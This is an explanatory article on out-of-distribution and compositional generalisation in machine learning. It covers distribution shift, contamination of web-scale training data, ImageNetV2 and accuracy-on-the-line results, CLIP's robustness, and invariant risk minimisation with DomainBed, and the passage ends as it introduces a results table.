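# Out-of-distribution generalisation and compositional skill acquisition in AI systems

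## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. An image classifier trained on photographs has this ability to some degree if it can name the animal in a pencil sketch, and so does a robot that can work in a kitchen unlike any in its training. Compositional generalisation is the more specific ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows what "purple" and "kettle" mean can pick out a purple kettle without ever having seen one. Researchers disagree about how far current AI systems can do either. They also disagree about whether the systems succeed by recombining what they have learned or because training sets have grown so large that little remains outside them.

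### Distributions and risk

A supervised learner trains on pairs of an input x, such as an image, and the correct output y, such as its label. The training distribution P gives the probability of each pair in the process that produced the training data. The test distribution Q gives the probability of each pair in the data that the trained system receives later, in testing or in use. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce.

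To say how well a predictor f does, one needs a loss, which scores each answer (1 for wrong and 0 for right, in the simplest case). The risk of f is its expected loss:

R(f, P) = the average of loss(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the learner sees only a finite sample from P. Training makes the average loss on the sample small, and statistical theory then says how far the true risk may lie above it. All of this helps in practice only if the test data come from P too. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, describe this "independent and identically distributed" assumption as the implicit condition behind deep learning's successes. Without it a further term appears, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as

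R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ,

where Δ is the price of moving from P to Q. More examples from P pin down the first term. On their own they reveal nothing about Δ.

### Kinds of shift

The probability of a pair (x, y) can be factored as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and the textbook kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to output stays the same, as when a hospital's new scanner produces grainier X-rays but fractures are still labelled as fractures. Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes but the inputs within each class look the same. During an influenza epidemic, for example, many more of a clinic's patients have influenza, but their symptoms are the usual ones. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that once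 marked a negative opinion and then becomes slang for something good, so that a classifier trained on the old usage labels a positive sentence as negative.

Each of these names applies only if the part it assumes to be stable does not change. If the new hospital also uses different criteria for a diagnosis, "covariate shift" is the wrong description, and a method that relies on it will fail. Zhao says the most common mistake in the area is to name the shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable.

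Ye and colleagues divide the territory differently. They look at features of the input that do not determine the right answer, such as the style of a drawing or the colour of a handwritten digit. Let z be such a feature, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in testing, and suppose that the labels are equally frequent in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that only one of the two distributions produces;

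correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that both produce, with the sum running over the labels y.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. If every training image is a photograph and every test image is a sketch, the diversity shift in style is 1, because the test consists entirely of a style that training lacked. The standard example of correlation shift is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green ink, where colour goes with the label in training and the association reverses in the test. If the two colours are equally common in both sets, and colour agrees with the label in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases, the diversity shift is 0, because no new colour appears, and the correlation shift is 0.8. A classifier trained only to minimise error will favour colour, because it is an easy cue and usually right in training, and will do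 far worse than guessing on the test.

Every finite sample has gaps, and whether a gap in the training data counts as a new region depends on how fast the right answer varies across it, as well as on where the data lie. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wavy surface, the product of two cosines. If the missing patches are small compared with the waves, neighbouring points fill them in and the test is an ordinary one. A single hole about as wide as a wave hides a whole rise or fall, which makes the test a diversity shift.

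### A grid of colours and shapes

For example, a learner might have to describe pictures of single objects, each in one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, which gives 100 possible combinations. The training set contains many pictures of some combinations and none of the others. Coverage is the share of combinations that appear in the training set.

A model that has trained on pictures of red circles and correctly describes a new picture of a red circle is generalising in the ordinary sense, because it has already seen that combination of colour and shape. If its training included red squares and blue circles but no red circles, a correct description is compositional generalisation, because the model has seen the colour and the shape but never together. If its training included nothing turquoise and no heptagons, it cannot describe a turquoise heptagon by recombining what it has learned,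 because it has learned neither component.

The red circle lies outside the support of the training distribution over whole objects, but its colour and shape each lie inside the support of their own distributions. Compositional generalisation looks more attainable than OOD generalisation at large because the test input is a new combination of familiar parts.

A training set can include every colour and every shape and still leave it unclear which of them a word refers to. If ten pictures each pair a different colour with a different shape (red circle, blue square, green star and so on), everything red is a circle, so the data do not settle whether "red" refers to the colour or the outline. A test on other pairings, such as a red square, then involves a correlation shift as well as new combinations, because colour no longer predicts shape in the same way. Real images can be arranged in a similar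 grid, by kind of object and style of picture. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses such a grid to test CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Its accuracy on sketches of the test classes was 19.5% after training on natural images alone and 36.9% after training on a diverse set that included sketches only of other classes. The ceiling, with sketches of the test classes included in training, was 44.3%. CLIP could therefore combine familiar classes with a familiar style, but only partly.

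Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "compositional" more loosely in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. They apply it to shifts in which several things change at once, as when a doctor asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients. In such cases the parts themselves may be new, which puts the case outside the grid.

A grid has a fixed size, but sentences, sums and plans can always get longer. Length generalisation, also called productivity, is correct behaviour on inputs or chains of steps longer than any in training. For example, a system that learned addition on five-digit numbers must apply the same carrying rule more times to add twenty-digit numbers. Systematicity means that anyone who can handle one combination of parts can also handle its rearrangements. People who understand "the dog chased the cat" also understand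 "the cat chased the dog". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a well-known argument against neural networks as models of the mind on this observation.

### Why no learner succeeds on every shift

Suppose training covers 99 cells of the grid and leaves out the green star, and the task is now to say whether an object is safe to touch. Two possible worlds agree on all 99 cells, but green stars are safe in the first and dangerous in the second. A learner receives the same data in either world, so it ends up with the same predictor (or, if it uses randomness, the same odds of each predictor). Whatever answer that predictor gives for green stars is wrong in one of the worlds.

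Zhao gives the general version. Let A be a set of inputs with zero probability in training and positive probability in the test, and suppose nothing constrains the labels on A. Construct two labelling rules that agree outside A and give opposite labels on it. No learner that sees only training data can guarantee low error under both rules. Every input in A that it labels correctly under one rule is labelled incorrectly under the other, so its two test error rates add up to at least the test probability of A. If a fifth of the test inputs lie in A, the learner's error rate is at least 10% under one of the two rules.

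A bigger network or more examples from the same source don't change this limit. Neither do unlabelled pictures of green stars, which show that such objects exist but not whether they are dangerous. People face the same limit. New information about A does change the situation, so the proof no longer applies to a system that can look something up, run an experiment or ask somebody. Wang and colleagues base much of their case for AI agents on this, and their clearest example is facts that postdate training.

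Any success outside the training support therefore depends on an assumption that rules one of the two worlds out. On the grid it might be that contributions add. Say the learner has to predict prices, and each price is an amount for the colour plus an amount for the shape. Then

price(red star) = price(red circle) + price(blue star) − price(blue circle),

and training on one full row and one full column, 19 cells in all, determines the other 81. Without the assumption those 81 prices could be anything. If the shop puts a surcharge on red stars in particular, a learner that assumes addition gets them wrong however much data it has from the 19 cells. Medicine has real surcharges of this kind, since two drugs that are each safe alone can be harmful together.

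A classical bound on error under a shift, due to Shai Ben-David and collaborators, shows what such assumptions buy. In Zhao's presentation it concerns a classifier h from some fixed class of candidates:

test error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + ½ d + λ.

The quantity d measures how much the disagreement between a pair of candidates can differ between the two sets of inputs. λ is the lowest combined training and test error that any single candidate achieves. A very flexible class contains pairs that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on A, which makes d large and the bound useless. A narrower class allows fewer such disagreements, so d tends to fall, but it is also more likely that no member fits both distributions, in which case λ rises. Building in structure involves the same trade-off, and it helps when the world has that structure.

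### When the training data are most of the web

When image classifiers were trained on curated sets of photographs, researchers could check what "out of distribution" meant. They knew what was in the training set, so they could add blur or noise to test images and be fairly sure that the model had not seen such damage before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) explain in *LAION-C* why this no longer works for models trained on web data. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of this type, consists of photographs with artificial blur, noise, weather effects and compression damage. LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, already contains many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't establish that a model can handle unfamiliar damage, because the model may have seen similar damage in training.

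Li and colleagues responded with distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web, such as pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures. To show that these images were further from LAION, they searched the collection for similar images, compared how hard models found the old and new tests, and measured the distance between the features that a network extracts from each set of images. That distance was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. All this evidence is indirect, and difficulty is an especially problematic measure. If a test counts as OOD because models fail it, then every test will look in-distribution for a model that generalises perfectly. The best models in the study already matched or beat the best human observers on the new images.

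Generalisation can be tested by removing images that resemble the test set from the training data, but the result depends on how resemblance is defined. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reported that pruning the training images most similar to the standard tests scarcely lowered CLIP's scores, which seemed to be good evidence of real generalisation. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that the pruned set still held around 11 million sketches, paintings and other renditions. Pruning had removed near-copies of the test images but left many others in the same styles, which they call domain contamination. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with renditions filtered out, its average accuracy on rendition tests was 22%, against about 41% for a random web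 sample of the same size. Both experiments can be sound, since they used different definitions of what the model had already seen, but the stricter definition reversed the conclusion.

The same problem is harder to detect in text, because developers usually look for leaked test questions by matching strings of words, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on reworded test questions. Scores rose on held-out questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks, and at realistic rates of contamination the gain could be as large as from training on exact copies. A rising score on unseen questions is therefore weaker evidence of broad ability than it appears.

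They could search for duplicates because Olmo 3's post-training data are open. Outsiders cannot do this for most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average disclosure score of major developers fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The index also added criteria and companies that year, so the fall may overstate the change in behaviour. There is also no single training distribution to inspect. A language model learns first from a huge body of text, then from examples of instructions and answers, then from rewards or preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that an input can be familiar from one stage but not from another. For example, a coding request in a strange format may involve only familiar code. If the model gets it wrong, the problem is its grasp of instructions, and adding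 more code to the first stage would be the wrong remedy.

Researchers have ways to work around the secrecy, but each has a drawback. *OODBench* (2026) measures how little its images overlap with the training data of open models and infers that the same holds for closed ones. This inference is weak because closed developers may have used quite different data, possibly including the benchmark's own images, which come from the public COCO collection. Another option is to train a small model on a corpus with known contents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses simple machine-written stories that are expected to contain no spelling mistakes. Typos should therefore be new to the model, and the experimenter controls how many words contain one. This makes it clear what counts as out-of-distribution, but the small model's behaviour may not carry over to a system trained on much of the internet.

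### Scale or structure

The case for scale usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps for a while, and then a general method using far more computation overtakes it. Deep search beat the chess programs that encoded human strategy, and 20 years later search and self-play did the same in Go. Statistical methods won in speech recognition, as learned features later did in vision. Sutton wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", and he concludes that researchers should build in only the general methods, search and learning, and let the system discover the contents of the world.

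Sutton writes about computation, not distribution shift, but his lesson can reasonably be extended to it. More varied data bring more of the world inside the training support, where the two-worlds argument does not apply. Variety also makes misleading cues less useful, because a model that has seen cows on beaches can no longer rely on grass to recognise them. And once a training set holds more combinations than a network can store individually, recombination may be the easiest way to fit it. On this view, compositional ability can emerge from training without being built in.

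Those who favour structure reply that training data can never keep up with the number of possible combinations. Ten attributes with ten values each make ten billion combinations, of which a billion distinct examples cover a tenth at most; with two more attributes, the share drops to a thousandth. Generalisation therefore depends on how the learner handles combinations it has not seen, which ordinary training does not directly constrain. That constraint has to come from an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. An architecture with separate reusable parts could supply it, and so could a training regime that makes the system practise recombination. Dimitriadis and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence. They removed connected regions from 40 tabular datasets and tested models inside those regions. A model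 that adds up smooth effects of single features and pairs of features lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a strong and more flexible method based on decision trees. This is a single comparison, limited to regions in the interior of the data, and tabular data is far removed from language or robotics.

The two camps' positions overlap. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution (the same detector applied at every position in an image) and certain invariances, which are built-in structure. Practice at recombination is also a form of learning, which his essay recommends. "Scale" can mean more data or more varied data, and one can increase without the other. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues increased the number of natural images from 4 million to 57 million, CLIP's accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at around 0.4 of what an equally large web sample gave. Data of the missing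 kind did close the gap. This counts against relying on quantity alone, but not against variety. It doesn't show how a model handles combinations that are still missing from varied data. To test that, an experimenter has to control which cells of the grid are empty.

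## Image classifiers on new photographs, sketches and renditions

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair", with about 1.28 million images for training and a separate set for testing. It was the main benchmark for image classifiers through the 2010s, and the best accuracy rose from 56.5% for AlexNet, an early deep network, to about 83% in 2018. The training and test photographs came from the same process, so these scores don't measure how accuracy changes when the distribution changes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested about the smallest change possible by building a new test set with the original procedure and running existing models on it.

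ImageNetV2 is a new set of 10,000 photographs. The candidate images came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, and dated from about the same years. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, picked out the images that showed a given class, following instructions modelled on the originals. Every model was less accurate on the new set than on the original, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point either way.

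One suspicion was that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. In that case the newer models, with more tuning behind them, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. In percentage points, the relation was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a point gained on the old test brought a little more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. This is strong evidence against overfitting that gets worse as models improve, though tuning could still have cost every model a similar amount.

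The other explanation is that the new photographs are harder. To test this, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool, using images that a larger share of workers had picked. In ImageNetV2 the average share was 0.73, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. With an average share of 0.85, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original, and with 0.93 it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks after AlexNet.

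This doesn't completely explain the drop, because workers picked the original test images at an average rate of 0.71, about the same as for ImageNetV2. But some images had only about ten votes, so their measured rates are noisy. Images that were included because their measured rate was high by chance may be harder than that rate suggests.

### Accuracy on the line

Why should hundreds of different networks lose accuracy in such a regular way? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Averaging over the images gives

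accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The inverse of Φ, called the probit, turns a classifier's accuracy on each of two tests into a straight-line function of s. The probit of accuracy on one test is therefore a straight-line function of the probit of accuracy on the other. If the two tests also have the same spread of difficulty, moving from one to the other lowers every classifier's accuracy by the same amount on the probit scale.

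The published scores fit this model well. ResNet-152, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0% on the new test, a loss of 0.34 on the probit scale. Subtracting the same 0.34 from other networks' original probit scores predicts 43% for AlexNet, which got 44.0%, and 73% for the best model, which got 72.2%. This doesn't prove that images have a single "difficulty", and Recht and colleagues present the model only as an illustration.

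In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity across several datasets and more than 3,000 trained models. Among 219 ImageNet models, a straight line on the probit scale accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. On datasets of small images, older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests also lay on the lines. Changing a network's size or training it for longer moved it along the line. So did varying the amount of training data from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. More data of the same kind therefore raises accuracy on both tests but leaves the relation between them unchanged. Classical bounds don't predict this, because they limit how far apart the two accuracies can be but don't determine where in that range a model will fall.

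The linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under a shift has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, a task from the WILDS collection of real-world shifts. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² (the share of variation the line explains) of 0.44, but the R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift.

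Drawing the line requires labelled examples from the new distribution, but people deploying a classifier often have only unlabelled images. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled images, for example by measuring how confident the model is or how often several models agree. The methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

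### Effective robustness

If accuracy on a shifted test rises whenever ordinary accuracy does, a high shifted score isn't in itself a sign of robustness. The size of the drop is also a poor measure, because a bad classifier has less to lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compare each model with the line. They define effective robustness as

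ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f),

where β is the shifted accuracy that the line for standard models predicts. A model on the line scores zero.

For example, ResNet-101 has 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNetV2. It actually gets 64.3%, so its effective robustness is −0.1 points, or practically none. A model that got 70% on the new test with the same ImageNet score would have an effective robustness of 5.6 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, which would change these figures slightly.)

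A training method can give a network positive effective robustness (ρ) and still lower its accuracy on the shifted test. Some networks in the study were trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames. But the training had lowered their accuracy overall, and the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points below an ordinary ResNet-50 on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues call this difference from the ordinary model relative robustness, and a useful method has to improve both measures.

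Hardly anything improved robustness to natural shifts. Of the 204 models tested, 86 had some feature meant to improve robustness, but success against artificial noise or blur seldom carried over to natural changes in the data. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. On shifts from one photographic dataset to another, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points higher than its accuracy on the original data predicted, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points higher. But one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.2 points lower than predicted. Quantity alone was evidently not enough, and even the best gains were small compared with a drop of 11 points or more.

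### CLIP against a ResNet of equal accuracy

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a much larger exception. It learned from 400 million images with their captions. To classify a picture, the user supplies the names of the classes, and the model picks the one whose description matches the picture best. It needs no labelled ImageNet examples, which is why researchers call this zero-shot classification. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, compares a version with a ResNet-101 that has exactly the same ImageNet accuracy:

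| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the ordinary test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, original procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | art and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
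| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The line predicts 64.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for both models. CLIP scores 5.7 points above that, which is its effective robustness, and its accuracy falls about half as much from ImageNet as the ResNet's does. CLIP's advantage is far larger on sketches and renditions, where no earlier method had come close to matching it.

CLIP's 88.9% in the table doesn't mean that it handles art better than photographs, because ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The ImageNet-A row is the least fair, and its 74-point gap is partly due to how the test was made. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper network of the same design with the same training data, so it shares many of those errors. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored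 near chance on this set, while accuracy climbed steeply for stronger ones.

All these sets are out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. CLIP was trained on 400 million web images, which may include many sketches and paintings. If so, the table compares a model tested on an unfamiliar style with one that was trained on that style.

### Where the gain came from

OpenAI suggested a different reason, that CLIP is more robust because nobody had optimised it for ImageNet. A classifier trained on ImageNet can exploit quirks of that dataset that are absent elsewhere, while a zero-shot model has no opportunity to learn them. This is probably part of the explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduces its robustness but leaves it with a significant advantage. If avoiding ImageNet were the whole explanation, fine-tuning should remove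 that advantage.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (an objective that rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption rather than to others). They dismissed size because earlier evidence showed that training on a random subset of the same data moves a model along the line.

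The effect of captions was harder to isolate, because the comparison requires the same images with and without them. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained CLIP on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. CLIP fell roughly on the ordinary ImageNet line, so the captions had given it essentially no robustness. The models were weak, though. The best CLIP version reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so the experiment can't rule out that captions help in some way at a much larger scale.

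They then ran roughly the reverse experiment, using varied images and as little language as possible. They took 15 million captioned pictures from the Flickr collection YFCC and first trained a network on the pictures alone. Next they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, used the matches as ordinary labels and discarded the text. This procedure used no language model but gave accuracy similar to CLIP training on the same collection. They also found that the prompts and the loss contributed little or nothing, and concluded from these experiments that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

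*Interpreting CLIP* supports this with a wider range of models. CLIP models trained on any of six large image-text collections were robust, but those trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs weren't. The mathematical model in Miller and colleagues also allows for this. Its classifiers stay on the line because their training data contain no information about the direction of the shift. Data from elsewhere can contain that information, and a classifier that has learned from it may rise above the line.

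"The training distribution" is still a vague answer. The web might contain near-copies of the test images, it might contain the same styles applied to other objects, or varied photographs might teach a network features general enough to work on drawings as well. The two filtering experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues help distinguish these explanations.

To measure how much CLIP's advantage depends on close matches to the test images, researchers pruned its training data until the remaining images were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. Most of the advantage remained. Filtering out renditions measures the effect of training on such styles at all, and it nearly halved accuracy on rendition tests.

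To see how both results can hold, suppose the test contains a pencil sketch of a violin. Pruning by similarity deletes very similar sketches of violins but may leave a sketch of a trumpet and an oil painting of a violin. CLIP can then learn the style from the trumpet sketch and the object from the painting. The filter for renditions deletes all three kinds of image.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* fits this reading. In its experiments, a diverse training set that included sketches only of other classes closed about 70% of the performance gap between training on natural images alone and training with sketches of the test classes. So a model that has been trained on a style with other objects does not need most of the close matches, but the style must be in the training data.

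When CLIP was trained only on natural photographs, its accuracy on renditions was still far above chance, so some of what it learns from photographs carries over to drawings. But most of the very large gains in the table above probably come from the variety of images on the web, as one would expect from the case for scale. The gains are much weaker evidence that CLIP can handle a style missing from its training data.

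### Tests for models trained on the web

General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Gemini struggled considerably with the six artificial distortions of LAION-C, although the best models in that study matched human performance. Comparing models with people helps explain the models' errors. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the classifiers' drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 reflects a weakness of the classifiers. When an image is also hard for people, a model may be wrong only because the distortion has destroyed too much of the picture.

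*OODBench* instead uses ordinary photographs from general collections and datasets of street scenes for self-driving cars. The tested model has to answer whether an image contains a given kind of object, and each question also appears in a negative form so that always answering "yes" scores no more than 50%. To find unusual cases, *OODBench* uses CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each image matches the name of an object in it. A model flags an object if the object's name scores very low or the name of something else scores higher. The hard split has about 18,000 questions on objects that both models flagged, and an easier split has about 22,000 on objects that only one flagged. The flagged objects are typically at the edge of a scene or in an unusual form. A single photograph could therefore supply both an ordinary question about a bus and an "out-of-distribution" question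 about a half-hidden handbag.

GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ordinary questions correctly and 65.1% of the hard ones. Gemini scored 91.1% and 63.5%. The best score on the hard questions was 68.7%, from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with only 7 billion parameters. Asking for a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before the answer) raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard questions to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the *ordinary* questions to 78.1%. The identifiable models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, so the scores shouldn't be taken to describe the best current systems.

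It is also debatable how much of this drop is due to distribution shift. Like ImageNet-A, *OODBench* selects cases on which some models do badly and then finds that related models do badly too. One of the ten models tested, LLaVA-NeXT, uses a CLIP network to process images, and CLIP is one of the two models used to score cases for selection. Using two scorers is itself awkward, because the tested models did better with one and most did better with three. *OODBench* treats this low point as the closest match to what is unfamiliar to the models, which comes close to defining unfamiliar as difficult. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scorers changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. But all four scorers learned by matching images with text, so this check can't exclude errors common to models trained in this way.

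## Training for invariance across several environments

A classifier trained on a narrow range of data may rely on cues that fail elsewhere. One remedy is to collect more varied data. Another is to use information about where each training example came from, because a cue that predicts the label equally well in every known setting is more likely to hold in a new one than a cue whose reliability varies between settings.

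*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in pictures from another, the background is a useful cue in both countries, but its reliability differs. The shape of a cow should be equally informative in both. Researchers normally pool and shuffle their data, which discards the evidence that distinguishes the two cues. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the data in separate environments, which might be countries, hospitals, cameras or years.

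They also give a small numerical example, in which the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The best linear prediction from both is

Y ≈ X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1).

If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is Y ≈ X₁ in both. This rule is less accurate on the training data, but it still works if something interferes with X₂. If a faulty instrument always reports X₂ as a million, predictions that use X₂ are off by more than 900,000.

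Some older methods fail on this example. One is to minimise the error in the worst environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, which leads to a large coefficient on X₂ whatever the weights. Another is to look for features with the same distribution in every environment, but this would exclude X₁, because its variance differs between environments.

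### The objective and its penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments, subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately.

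The sum rewards accuracy, and the condition excludes features whose relation to the label varies across environments. If Φ retains information about the background of a photograph, the best classifier for the second country gives green more weight than the best one for the first, so no single w satisfies the condition.

Solving this directly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment at each step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

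minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictor's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the error in environment e. It is zero if the outputs have the right scale for that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

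Suppose a cue agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of equal size. A classifier that uses only this cue and trains on the pooled data becomes 85% confident, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. If the outputs are log-odds, the right multiplier would be about 0.80 in the first and 1.27 in the second, so neither derivative is zero and the classifier is penalised. It would not be penalised if the cue agreed with the label 75% of the time in both environments. A classifier that always outputs zero also avoids the penalty, which is why the formula also needs the ordinary error term.

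### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, a set of red and green digits that is the standard example of a correlation shift. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They chose the colours so that colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%, because a digit's shape doesn't indicate whether its label was flipped. One that uses only colour averages 85% in training and 10% in the test.

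Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained in the ordinary way on greyscale images, which therefore could not use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM closed about nine-tenths of the gap in test accuracy between ordinary training and the greyscale network, although nobody had specified that colour was the misleading cue.

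The flipped labels matter to this result because, without them, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would not, so ordinary training could reach a lower error by learning shape. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may find the invariant rule when some rule has zero error in every environment and there is data from enough environments.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

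By 2020 there were dozens of methods for learning from several environments, also called domains, but researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and compared ordinary training with eight of these methods, including IRM. Others among the eight match the distribution of features across domains, give more weight to domains with larger errors, or blend images from different domains.

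DomainBed has seven image datasets. Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial, and the domains in Rotated MNIST are digits at different angles. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet vary the picture style, for example from photographs to sketches. VLCS combines several collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. Each domain serves in turn as the test set, with the others used for training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

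Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or IRM's λ. Researchers normally choose them using held-out data from the test distribution, but here that distribution is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing them. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third, which they call an oracle, uses labelled images from the test domain, so it is not a legitimate way to compare methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

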